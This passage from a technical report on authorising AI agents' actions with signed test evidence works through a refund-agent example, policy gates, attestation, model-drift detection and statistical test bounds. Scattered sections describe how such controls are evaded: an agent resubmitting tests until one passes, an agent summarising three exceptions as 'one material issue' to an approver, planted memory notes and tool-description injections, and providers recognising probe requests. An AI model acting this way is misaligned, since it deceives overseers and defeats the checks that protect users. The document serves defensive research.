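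In this scheme, revocation isn't retroactive. A payment made on December 9 remains authorized because the gate's decision was correct given what anyone knew then. The shop would still want to review the payments it made under the faulty record. If the gate can't reach the revocation log, it can't confirm that the record is valid, and under Zabolotnii's rule an unknown result on a mandatory check blocks the action, as a failure does. Short-lived attestations reduce the dependence on the log, because if the registry stops issuing them for version 14, the last one expires within five minutes.

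### What other gates read

Most published gates don't read test results. The Open Agent Passport comes close to the refund example because it includes a ready-made refund policy. The agent must supply an amount, a currency and a reason code. The gate denies the refund if the amount exceeds the limit in the agent's passport, or if the currency or reason is not on its list. The policy also requires an assurance level of at least L2, but an untested agent could meet this requirement because the levels mainly reflect how well the registry has verified the agent's owner. L2 requires a verified GitHub account, L3 a verified internet domain, and the highest levels government identification or financial records.

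A developer could copy the tested maximum of $200 into the passport, and the gate would then enforce it. But the gate would have no link from that number to the test, so it couldn't withdraw the permission when the test record expired. Within its scope, this kind of rule can be very effective. Uchibeke offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could manipulate an agent. Under a permissive policy, social engineering succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. The gate takes about 53 milliseconds per decision, so it would add less than two minutes a day to the refund agent's work.

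The security framework in *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) uses behavior certificates, which list the tools, files and commands an agent may use. The developer can issue the certificate, or an organization can inspect the agent and sign its own. Testing is optional, but an organization may use automated security tests to decide whether to approve deployment. The certificate would then depend on testing, but the gate would check only the list of permissions. Neelou and colleagues warn that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security.

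The gate in Errico's specification uses far more information about the current session. Its inputs include the tool, the parameters, the identities of the user and the agent, the original request, the data the agent has read, and risk signals such as anomaly scores. It also measures how far the latest action has drifted from what the user asked for. Like *ToolGuardian*, it can therefore deny an action because of what happened earlier in the session. For example, it can block an email to an outsider after the agent has read customer records. The specification does not use the agent's test results.

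Wang's gate builds a certificate with five checkpoints for each action. It first decides whether the action is admissible, then opens a record of the action, saves the assumptions behind it, waits for approval if the policy requires it, and finally adds the outcome. The decision depends on where the action sends data, whether that destination is public, whose account the agent is using, and whether the action can be reversed. On Wang's 96 benchmark cases, the gate chose the right route every time, compared with 58.3% for fixed rules. Without the information about destinations and accounts, its accuracy fell to 87.5%. Wang wrote the benchmark and has kept the scenarios private, so the perfect score mostly shows that the software follows its own categories. The drop is more informative because it shows how much the gate relies on that information.

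Microsoft's toolkit combines rules for each tool call with a record of past conduct. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes a trust score from 0 to 1,000 with five tiers, as well as approval by several people and a switch that shuts an agent down. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* gives the formula:

```
trust score = 0.35 × compliance with policy
            + 0.25 × task success
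            + 0.25 × absence of anomalies
            + 0.15 × identity
```

Each part also runs from 0 to 1,000. A new agent with a registered identity and a verified sponsor starts at 600 without passing any test. Under the guide's conservative settings, that is enough to write data, but sending email requires 700 and deploying software requires 800. An agent's score falls after policy violations, failures and long inactivity, and recovers with good behavior.

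The formula lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. An agent with full marks for compliance, anomalies and identity but zero for task success would score 750. That puts it in the "Trusted" tier, which typically comes with access to sensitive data. The score also doesn't record the conditions in which the agent earned it. The refund agent could build a high score from thousands of $50 refunds in English and still have that score when a Spanish speaker asks for $600. Replacing the model doesn't by itself change any of the four parts.

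Zabolotnii tested this kind of offsetting on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. One gate required every check to pass. Another added up weighted risk signals and refused the action if the total reached a threshold. With the weights and threshold from a published example, the scoring gate let through 56 of the 63 cases it should have blocked.

Suppose a scoring gate has a threshold of 0.6 and gives three risks weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. No single risk reaches the threshold, so the gate allows an action that has only one of them. If the threshold drops to 0.2, any one risk is enough to block the action, and the gate behaves exactly like a strict gate, which requires every check to pass. Zabolotnii proves that, under stated conditions, the two gates agree on every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. After it was tuned in hindsight,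 the scoring gate matched the strict one on all 174 cases.

The strict gate did much worse on cases that its designer hadn't anticipated. A model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks, and 79 of them contained a planted problem. The strict gate and the tuned scoring gate each let 35 of those 79 through, because no check looked for the problems in them. Combining checks properly is useful, but it can't make up for a missing check. If the refund agent's policy never mentions language, the language entry in the test record won't affect the decision, however strict the rest of the policy is.

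The table compares the designs by what they read at the moment of decision.

| Design | What the gate reads | Does it use evidence from testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Salfeld-Nebgen's hub | Signed facts from separate sources | Yes, in the example about the software for release |
| Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' VeriWeave Govern | Rules, identity, required documents | Only if a policy requires it |
| Zabolotnii's contract | Mandatory checks on evidence, components and reviewers | Only if a policy requires it |
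| Neelou and colleagues' A2AS | Declared permissions | Only if the signer used it earlier |
| Uchibeke's passport | Identity, capability, parameters, limits | No |
| Errico's specification | Tool, parameters, identity, session history, risk signals | No |
| Wang's certificate | Action, destination, account, approvals | No |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Tool call, identity, past conduct | No |

Tuan and Sanyal's Trust Certificate contains tests of the agent itself, but their proposed gate would check it only once, before deployment. A gate that compares each action with the conditions the agent was tested under, as in the refund example, would have to combine the certificate with something like Salfeld-Nebgen's hub.

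### False statements with valid signatures

The main objection to this approach is that a valid signature shows who made a statement, not that the statement is true. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts this and calls the integrity of the sources a foundational assumption. If someone steals the test system's key, the hub will accept any test result the thief writes. Bhadane and colleagues accept the same limit. Their controller can establish that the required evidence is present, where it came from, and whether it agrees with the other recorded facts, but it sends the question of whether a well-supported assessment is correct to a person because it can't establish that itself.

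An attester can mislead a gate without forging anything. The refund agent's developers wrote its scenarios, ran the tests and signed the record, and they want to launch the product. They could choose easy scenarios and report the results honestly. The usual remedy is to separate the roles, so that the party who wants the action isn't the one who vouches for it.

However, separate sources provide less protection when each covers different facts, as in the deployment example. If an attacker controls the test system, nothing from the code reviewers or the scanner would contradict a false test result. The attacker can falsify only the conditions that the test system covers, but those may be the ones that matter. A cross-check needs two sources for the same fact, such as the test system and an outside laboratory that reruns some of the 300 refund scenarios. Even that would miss a problem that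 none of the scenarios tests. And if one administrator can sign for all three services, the gate is relying on that one person despite requiring three signatures.

The courier arrangement adds a smaller weakness. The agent can't leave out the security scan, because the hub checks for completeness, but it could repeatedly request a test that sometimes fails and submit only the run that passed. The test system can prevent this by including the number of runs in its attestation.

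Human approval has similar problems. Errico trusts approvers only partly, because attackers may deceive or pressure them and because people who face hundreds of requests may start approving without reading. Even an honest approval can be worthless. In an insurance example from Bhadane and colleagues, a program finds three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines in an application for $8.2 million of property cover. The agent summarizes them as "one material issue" and recommends the policy. A junior underwriter approves it from the summary, although a risk of this size requires a senior underwriter. The controller can catch both the lack of authority and the misleading summary, because it checks authority for the particular case and keeps the original findings separate from the agent's summary.

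### Changes after the check, and harm in small steps

Evidence that was true can also become false before the agent acts. Bhadane and colleagues describe a claims agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, and then a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid but no longer justifies the payment. Rechecking the amount at payment would catch this case. Their controller goes further and stores every fact, rule version and authority that the decision relied on. If any of them changes, the permission lapses, and it stays lapsed even if the old value returns. No relevant update may occur between the final check and the payment.

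In a replay of 42 scripted cases, this controller identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the 15 actions in time and had to compensate for the other, which had already taken effect. The comparison system, by design, never rechecked an approval, so the result doesn't show that this controller is better than other gates that check at the moment of payment.

Salfeld-Nebgen relies on short expiry times, which reduce but don't eliminate the time in which a fact can change between attestation and action. Suppose the order system attests at 2:00 that nobody has refunded an order, and an employee refunds it by phone at 2:02. If the attestation is valid until 2:05, the refund agent can still use it at 2:03 and pay the customer twice. For facts that change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests another check immediately before the action. In this example, the payment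 system is the best place for that check because it can refuse a second refund on the same order regardless of the attestation.

An agent can also reach a forbidden result through permitted steps, and Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub doesn't prevent this. Suppose the shop starts allowing partial refunds and drops its requirement that an order has had no earlier refund. The refund agent still can't pay $600 at once, but it could pay $200 three times on the same order, and each payment would fall within the tested range. A limit on the total refunded per order would prevent this, if someone thought to include it. Other combinations are harder to list in advance. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and post to a chat service, and so could publish the customer list. As of April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit checked each call separately, and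 rules for whole sequences were still on its roadmap.

Errico's session history can expose such a sequence if the steps occur in the same session, but an attacker could spread them over several conversations or customer accounts. Human review is the usual fallback, but a reviewer who sees only the current $200 refund has no more reason to refuse it than the gate did. The reviewer would also need to see the two earlier payments.

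## How can anyone check that the agent now running is the one that was tested?

In the refund example, the hub treated the agent requesting $140 as version 14, the version the developers had tested, without checking that it was. Suppose someone has since edited the agent's instructions, or the supplier of its model has updated the model. The test record is still genuine and valid until February, but it describes a different agent. The shop can check its own files quite easily, but it is much harder to check a model that runs on another company's machines.

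### Hashing the parts

The manifest in the refund agent's test record should list hashes of the instructions, the code for both tools, the tool descriptions that the model reads, and the surrounding program with its settings. It should also include a hash of the gate's policy, because someone could later relax a limit that applied during the tests. A startup check can then detect a change to any of these files, but it can't determine whether the change matters.

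Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a public draft from the US research organization MITRE, that model weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, so hashing them at every start would take too long. They recommend storing the weights with a type of encryption that detects tampering. Decryption fails if anyone has altered the file, so the program checks the weights as it loads them. They also advise developers to keep system prompts, filter rules and safety policies in separate files. If these are part of the program's code, a hash can show that the package has changed, but not that the change was to a safety rule.

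### When the model belongs to a provider

If the shop rents its model, the manifest can identify the model only by name, and the name can stay the same while the system behind it changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists what a provider can change without telling anyone, including the weights, hidden system prompts, misuse filters and serving software. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

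Providers also sell dated versions, which developers widely treat as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested that assumption using a field that OpenAI attached to its responses to identify the configuration that produced them. From March to May 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, with the same account and settings. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different identifiers, and the least stable, the undated GPT-4.1, returned 223. No identifier accounted for more than 18.8% of a model's responses. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

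A new identifier doesn't have to mean new behavior, since it may only reflect different hardware or serving software. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked at the outputs instead. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (models offered by particular providers) every hour and asked for one token, a short piece of text, in return. Some interfaces also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each of the top candidates for that token. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed the model, partly because each request shares a processor with others. The test therefore compares averages:

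```
S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|
```

Here n is the number of different tokens seen, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in two sets of responses. To check whether S could be due to chance, the test shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled S is at least as large as the original. In tests on 290 modified copies of five small models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while the two older methods tested would cost $146 and $332.

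Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a model would have about a one-in-five chance of changing during the three months for which the refund agent's record is valid. The risk varied greatly by provider. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes, while GPT-4o hosted by Microsoft's Azure showed one. No provider confirmed a change, but two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

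One dated version of GPT-4o appears in both studies. It returned 129 identifiers in two months of 2026, but its outputs showed no detectable change in the second half of 2025. This suggests that many configuration changes barely affect the output, though the comparison is loose because the periods don't overlap.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Open weights therefore help the shop only if it runs the model itself. A hosting company might also save money by secretly serving a cheaper model or a compressed copy of the right one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution.

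Chauvin and colleagues' method needs log probabilities, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to models, returned them. A newer method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), needs only the output text and costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best method of that kind. Another newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), can detect with a few hundred requests a provider that substitutes another model in only 10% of its responses. It met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints.

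*AgentProv* (2026) may describe the most relevant test for an agent. It gives the model fixed situations and compares its choices of tool with those of a trusted reference. Tests based on text can wrongly flag an honest provider that has only added its own system prompt. The refund shop could build a similar test from its own cases, such as a late parcel or a repeated claim, and record how often the model looks up the order, pays the refund, or passes the case to a person.

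All these tests work best for detecting changes that nobody is trying to hide. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider who recognizes the test requests can keep answering them as before. The shop can still use such a test. If it detects a change, the gate could lower the refund limit until the developers have repeated their 300 scenarios.

### Remote attestation

An attacker who controls the shop's server can defeat a hash check by running a modified agent and sending the gate the hashes of version 14. Remote attestation makes this much harder because the processor itself signs the hashes. It requires a trusted execution environment (or enclave), which is a hardware-protected area of a processor that can prove which software it is running. The enclave also encrypts its memory so that the company that owns the machine can't read it.

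Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define the standard roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party uses the result. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the evidence comes about on current chips. If the refund agent ran in an enclave, there would be four steps:

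1. Measurement: as the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The last hashes cover the agent's own program and files.
2. Signature: the verifier sends a random number. The chip adds it to a report containing the hashes, and signs the report with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at startup, so that others can open an encrypted connection to this software and no other.
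3. Appraisal: the verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the chip is genuine. It then compares the hashes with reference values, in this case the ones in the test record's manifest.
4. Decision: the gate, as the relying party, applies its own policy to the verifier's finding. It might allow payments up to $200 if everything matches, and none otherwise.

The gate could also withhold the payment credential until the appraisal succeeds, much as Google withholds credentials from programs that don't meet its policies.

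A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to publish their source code and make builds reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild the software and get the same hash. The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are secret, so users have to trust the chip maker for those. An attacker who extracted the chip's secrets could forge reports.

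Even a genuine report can be out of date. Trask and colleagues note that if an enclave allows remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed the report. The software has to rule this out in advance. Spina and colleagues criticize the common practice of checking only at startup, because a program that passes may load unauthorized code an hour later. Their framework repeatedly checks the hardware, the installed software and its behavior while the program runs. If a check fails, the organization can cut off the program's access to encryption keys or block its traffic.

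If the refund agent's model is rented, the agent would need two reports. The shop's enclave can prove which program is sending requests to the provider, but not which weights produce the responses. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had not documented using enclaves to run their models. None of the four vendors it examined offered this protection through its developer interface. For those models, the shop has to rely on the provider's word and on statistical tests.

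### Attestable Audits

With the provider's cooperation, remote attestation can link a test result to the model that later answers a user. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for three parties who don't trust one another. The model provider won't reveal the weights, the auditor won't reveal the test questions, and the user wants proof that the model answering is the one the auditor tested. The system consists of three protocols, each of which runs in an enclave:

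1. Prepare, an optional step, makes a smaller copy of the model. The provider uploads the encrypted model M. The enclave reduces the precision of its weights to produce a quantized copy, M_q, and returns it encrypted. It also publishes a signed statement, containing the hashes of both, that M_q came from M.
2. Attestable Audit runs the test. The provider uploads M_q, and the auditor uploads the audit code AC and the audit data AD, all encrypted. The enclave runs the code against the model in a sandbox and produces one overall result, R. It publishes R with an attestation that links it to the hashes of M_q, AC and AD.
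3. Inference serves the user. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations, and the provider loads the model. If the model's hash doesn't match the attested one, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise the user sends an encrypted prompt p and receives a response x, with an attestation that covers the model's hash, p, x and R.

The third protocol is the most useful for a gate. If the refund agent's model ran under this protocol, each proposed payment could come with proof of which model had proposed it and how that model had scored. The attestation covers only a model, so the developers would still have to add the agent's instructions and tools.

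The published pseudocode for the second protocol has a flaw. The enclave signs the hashes of the model and the audit, but not R, which it publishes separately. Implementations should include R in the signed data. Otherwise, someone could attach a better score to a genuine attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU (the chip normally used for AI). They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, quantized to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (requests that may provoke toxic responses). The table compares the enclave with three setups without one.

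| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity to reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. The first figure matches the table, but the second is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the GPU's ($2.61 to $0.12). At $5.80, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

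The prototype would also be too slow for the refund agent. If each refund required 100 tokens of output, a single enclave would need about 30 hours to process one day's 2,000 refunds. The prototype is slow almost entirely because it lacks a GPU, since the enclave itself reduced the speed only from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use.

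### Auditing one model and serving another

The Prepare protocol lets a provider have the quantized copy audited and then serve the full model. Schnabl and colleagues regard the audit of the copy as a valid approximation for the full model, but the attestation proves only that the copy came from the full model, not that the two behave alike.

In the prototype, the quantized model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model on the GPU. The difference in precision could explain the gap, but so could a difference in how much text the models could process at once. In a separate comparison of the 2-, 4- and 8-bit versions, the 4-bit version answered 56.2% of the MMLU questions correctly and the 8-bit version 57.5%, excluding responses the grading software couldn't read. The three versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic responses, respectively, to 500 prompts. That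 comparison didn't include the full-precision model, which is the one a provider would want to serve.

Two versions with similar totals may also fail in different cases, since the 12 toxic responses from one may be to different prompts than the 11 from another. A refund agent that passes all 300 scenarios with a 4-bit model will probably pass most of them with the full-precision model. But without rerunning the scenarios, the developers won't know which ones, if any, it would fail, and each failure may be a wrong payment.

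It is riskier to test the full model and then serve a quantized copy, which a provider could do to save money. A gate can avoid both problems by requiring the serving model's hash to match the tested model's, and it shouldn't accept proof that one model was derived from the other as a substitute.

### Enclaves with GPUs

Providers can now run a model in an enclave without shrinking it. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, in an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google's cloud. The evaluators' private prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed them before. Google couldn't see the prompts, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

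The guarantees were weaker than intended. The evaluators accepted that they couldn't inspect some of Google's code for running the model because it was proprietary. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to reproduce its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The enclave was temporary, and the procedure gives customers who later use Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite no way to check that it is running the same weights. The test therefore covered the second of Schnabl and colleagues' protocols but not the third.

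Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% from earlier work by NVIDIA but didn't measure it themselves. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the overhead on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips by running the same models on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. For a model with 229 billion parameters, confidential computing reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

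Standard software can lose 30% to 40% instead. The calculations run at full speed, but the processor has to encrypt every command it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In a test program that sent 181 commands for every token, each token took 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the program bundled the commands. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they didn't measure attestation or startup time. But their figures are similar to those in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), which reports an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion one.

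The computing overhead of attestation is now too low to be a good reason for leaving the serving model unattested. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed them more than computing overhead did.

### A signed record of the running system

*TRACE* (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for signed records of what an agent ran and under which rules. It appeared as a preview in June 2026. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over its governance, and named AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute as its developers. The published example describes a payments agent. These are its main fields:

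| Field | Content in the example | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Identity of the agent | Running system |
| `model` | Provider, name, version, hash of the weights | Running system |
| `runtime` | Type of chip, measurement of the software | Running system |
| `policy` | Hash and version of the policy, and whether the system enforces it | Running system |
| `data_class` | "confidential" | Data in use |
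| `tool_transcript` | Hash of the tool-call log, number of calls | Actions taken |
| `build_provenance` | SLSA level, builder, hash | How developers built it |
| `appraisal` | Verifier, its verdict and the policy it applied | Check of the evidence |

The remaining fields give the format, the time, a public log entry and a key. None of the fields in the example concerns testing. The `appraisal` status, "affirming", means that the evidence satisfied the verifier's policy, though a reader could easily mistake it for a safety verdict. That policy could require a passed test, but the gate's owner would have to read it to find out.

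The example also has no field for the agent's instructions or memory, though the software measurement may cover the instructions if they are part of the package. The hash of the weights may not be a hardware measurement either. The example names a Claude model from Anthropic, and the chip in the record is an AMD processor. If the model runs on Anthropic's servers, that processor never loaded the weights, so it can't have measured them. The hash would then be a statement from the provider, even though the record has a hardware signature.

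A gate could still use *TRACE* together with a test record. It would check that the model, policy and build hashes in the *TRACE* record match the manifest in the test record, and then apply the tested limits. However, the *TRACE* record counts the tool calls, so it can't be complete until the agent has made them. Before a payment, the gate would have to rely on the parts that already exist, such as the software measurement. The complete record is more useful to an auditor afterwards.

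### Changes after approval

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured what happens when someone changes an approved agent. They simulated a group of organizations whose agents handle tasks such as admissions and financial aid. Before an agent's model runs, their software compares the model, one of the tools and a hash of the instructions with the approved versions. They ran each attack on five models with five wordings, three times each. A panel of language models judged the outcomes.

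| Change to the agent | Attacks stopped without the check | Attacks stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 0% | 100% |
| Tampered tool | 81% | 100% |
| Replaced instructions | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, an attack failed only when the model refused to go along with it. The substitute model did its job, so nothing looked wrong. The perfect scores are unsurprising, because the check looks for exactly these three changes. The simulation also ran in one process, so nobody tested whether an attacker could falsify the report. In the version that Nguyen and Husain released for real use, the agent's host writes the report. A compromised host can falsify it, though hardware attestation would make that harder.

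Unapproved prompt edits also happen outside simulations. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt three times in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. If the gate compares the running prompt's hash with the tested prompt's hash, it will block the agent regardless of who made the edit or why.

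Tools are harder to identify. Nguyen and Husain's check identifies a tool by its module and function names, so a malicious update that kept both names would pass. A hash of the code would detect the change. The tool's description needs a hash too, because the model reads it when deciding what to do. If someone adds "always refund the full order value" to the payment tool's description, the refund agent may start overpaying even though the tool's code hasn't changed.

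Suppose the refund agent uses a connector, a program that links it to a delivery company's tracking service. If the connector runs on the shop's server, the shop can hash it and refuse updates until somebody has reviewed them. If it runs on the delivery company's server, an update changes nothing on the shop's server. The gate can check whether the tool descriptions have changed each time the agent connects, but a malicious update could leave the descriptions unchanged and start copying customers' addresses. To detect this, the shop would need an attestation from the delivery company's server. Without one, the shop can limit the damage by sending the connector only a parcel number.

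A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Adding one is like editing the prompt and installing a tool at once. If the refund agent can download skills while it works, a manifest made at startup won't list them, so the gate has to check each skill as the agent loads it.

If the refund agent keeps notes on its conversations, its memory will change by design after every customer, and one of those notes could read "managers have approved refunds up to $500". A hash can't distinguish this note from a harmless one about a late parcel. The shop could start every conversation from the memory the developers tested, but the agent would then forget a customer's previous complaint. Schnabl and colleagues do something similar for privacy, using a new enclave for each user session that retains nothing from earlier ones.

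Spina and colleagues suggest a less drastic method for documents that a model looks up as it works. The developer signs a list of approved sources, and the system flags or blocks connections to any others. The documents in those sources can still change. A similar rule for memory would let the refund agent save facts from the order system but not instructions from customers. If the false $500 approval came from a customer, this rule would keep it out, provided the software can tell the two kinds of entry apart.

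### Does every change void the record?

Under the strictest rule, any change to the agent voids its test record. Zabolotnii's rule for human approvals and the Trust Certificate's version requirement both work this way. Nobody has to judge whether a change matters, and an attacker can't pass off a harmful edit as a minor one. But how strict the rule is depends on which parts of the agent it covers. If it covered the configuration of a hosted OpenAI model, the record would rarely match, since even the most common identifier in Ristea and Mavroudis's data appeared in fewer than one in five responses. If it covered memory, the record would last for only one conversation.

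The alternative is to let small changes through after a partial retest. This works only if people can tell which changes will have small effects, and the size of an edit is a poor guide. Tuan and Sanyal created a serious fault in a banking agent by changing a threshold in its instructions from 10 days to 30. Replacing the model can also remove a protection that seemed to belong to the whole agent. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, two of the five models never resisted instructions hidden in the data they read, while another resisted 93% of the time. By contrast, reducing the precision of Llama 3.1 8B's weights from 8 bits to 4 altered weights throughout the model but lowered its MMLU score by only 1.3 percentage points. The single training step that Chauvin and colleagues could detect may also make no practical difference, because their test measures whether the output has shifted, not whether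 it has become worse. None of these experiments measured how often a partial retest would miss a harmful change.

The refund shop can avoid much of this uncertainty because its 300 scenarios run automatically and a script grades them. It can repeat all of them after every change, however small. Attack testing and human review take much longer, so these are the steps worth rationing. A reasonable policy might look like this:

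| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Spelling correction in the greeting | Repeat the 300 scenarios |
| New refund rule in the instructions | Repeat them, add cases on both sides of the rule, have a person review the edit |
| Alarm from the test of the hosted model | Lower the limit to $50 until the agent has passed the scenarios again |
| New model, tool or skill | Void the record and test everything again, including attacks |
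| New memory from an approved source | Keep the record, if the tests included an agent with a full memory |

When the new version passes its retest, it should get a new record with its own hashes and date. The old record should stay unchanged because it is still true of version 14.

Small changes also add up. If a reviewer compares each new version only with the one before it, version 24 could be very different from version 14 even though no single edit changed more than a sentence. The reviewer should therefore compare each version with the last fully tested one, and the policy should limit how many edits developers can make before running the full set of tests again.

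## How much permission can passed tests and human approvals justify?

After a gate confirms that version 14 is running, it has to decide how much version 14 may do. The test record shows no wrong refunds in 300 scenarios. Even an agent that gets one refund in 300 wrong would produce that result more than a third of the time.

### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose the agent gets each refund wrong with probability p. Its chance of completing n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

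```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n
```

A clean record would be even less likely at any higher failure rate. The formula dates from 1983, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, so a refund agent that handles 2,000 refunds a day could be getting about 20 of them wrong. It may well do better, but these tests can't show that.

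Bounding the rate of wrong refunds at 1 in 10,000, or one every five days, takes about 30,000 trials without a wrong refund. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing reinforcement-learning systems, likewise reports that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted one.

The refund figures are original calculations, not published results. They assume that the trials are independent, that the scenarios represent real requests, and that the grader makes no mistakes. The next section covers how well scenarios represent real use.

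*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) expresses the same limit as a probability. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some period without failure should give it an even chance of running as long again without failure. By that reasoning, after 300 clean trials the refund agent has an even chance of handling its next 300 refunds without a mistake, and a 300/(300 + 2,000), or 13%, chance of handling a full day's 2,000. After 30,000 clean trials, its chance of a full day without a mistake would be 94%.

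A developer's track record adds only limited confidence in its next agent. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if all n of a developer's previous products succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If its first five agents were all reliable, that would justify 86% confidence in the sixth, provided it is similar to the others.

Testing can't provide enough evidence for the most critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. The paper allows an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. The refund agent is closer to that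 case, because its developers can simulate thousands of refunds in parallel, which makes thirty thousand trials expensive but possible.

### Related trials and faulty graders

The developers can't get 30,000 independent trials by running their 300 scenarios 100 times each. Repetition shows how consistently the agent handles those 300 cases, but provides little information about others. Even the original 300 may not be independent. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scenarios per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the developers wrote 12 templates with 25 variations each, and ρ is 0.1, their 300 trials count as about 88 independent ones. The bound then rises to roughly 3.3%, or 67 wrong refunds a day. Kaur calls this correction a rough guide because it adjusts the variance and doesn't give an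 exact count of trials.

Simulating more trials solves only part of the problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the grader. If the refund agent's grading script randomly misses half of all wrong payouts, the bound doubles to 2%, or 40 a day. More trials can make up for random misses.

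Passed tests can't make up for an error that the grader shares with the agent, however many trials are run. Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but the developers write "30 days of the order" in both the agent's instructions and the grading script. The script will approve every wrong decision that results from this error. A second grader, written by someone who has seen only the shop's published refund rules, would have a better chance of exposing the mistake.

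False alarms also matter, because someone who expects them may dismiss a real alarm. A script that wrongly flags one correct refund in 1,000 would produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 trials. Tuan and Sanyal leave calibrating their language-model grader against human judgment to future work.

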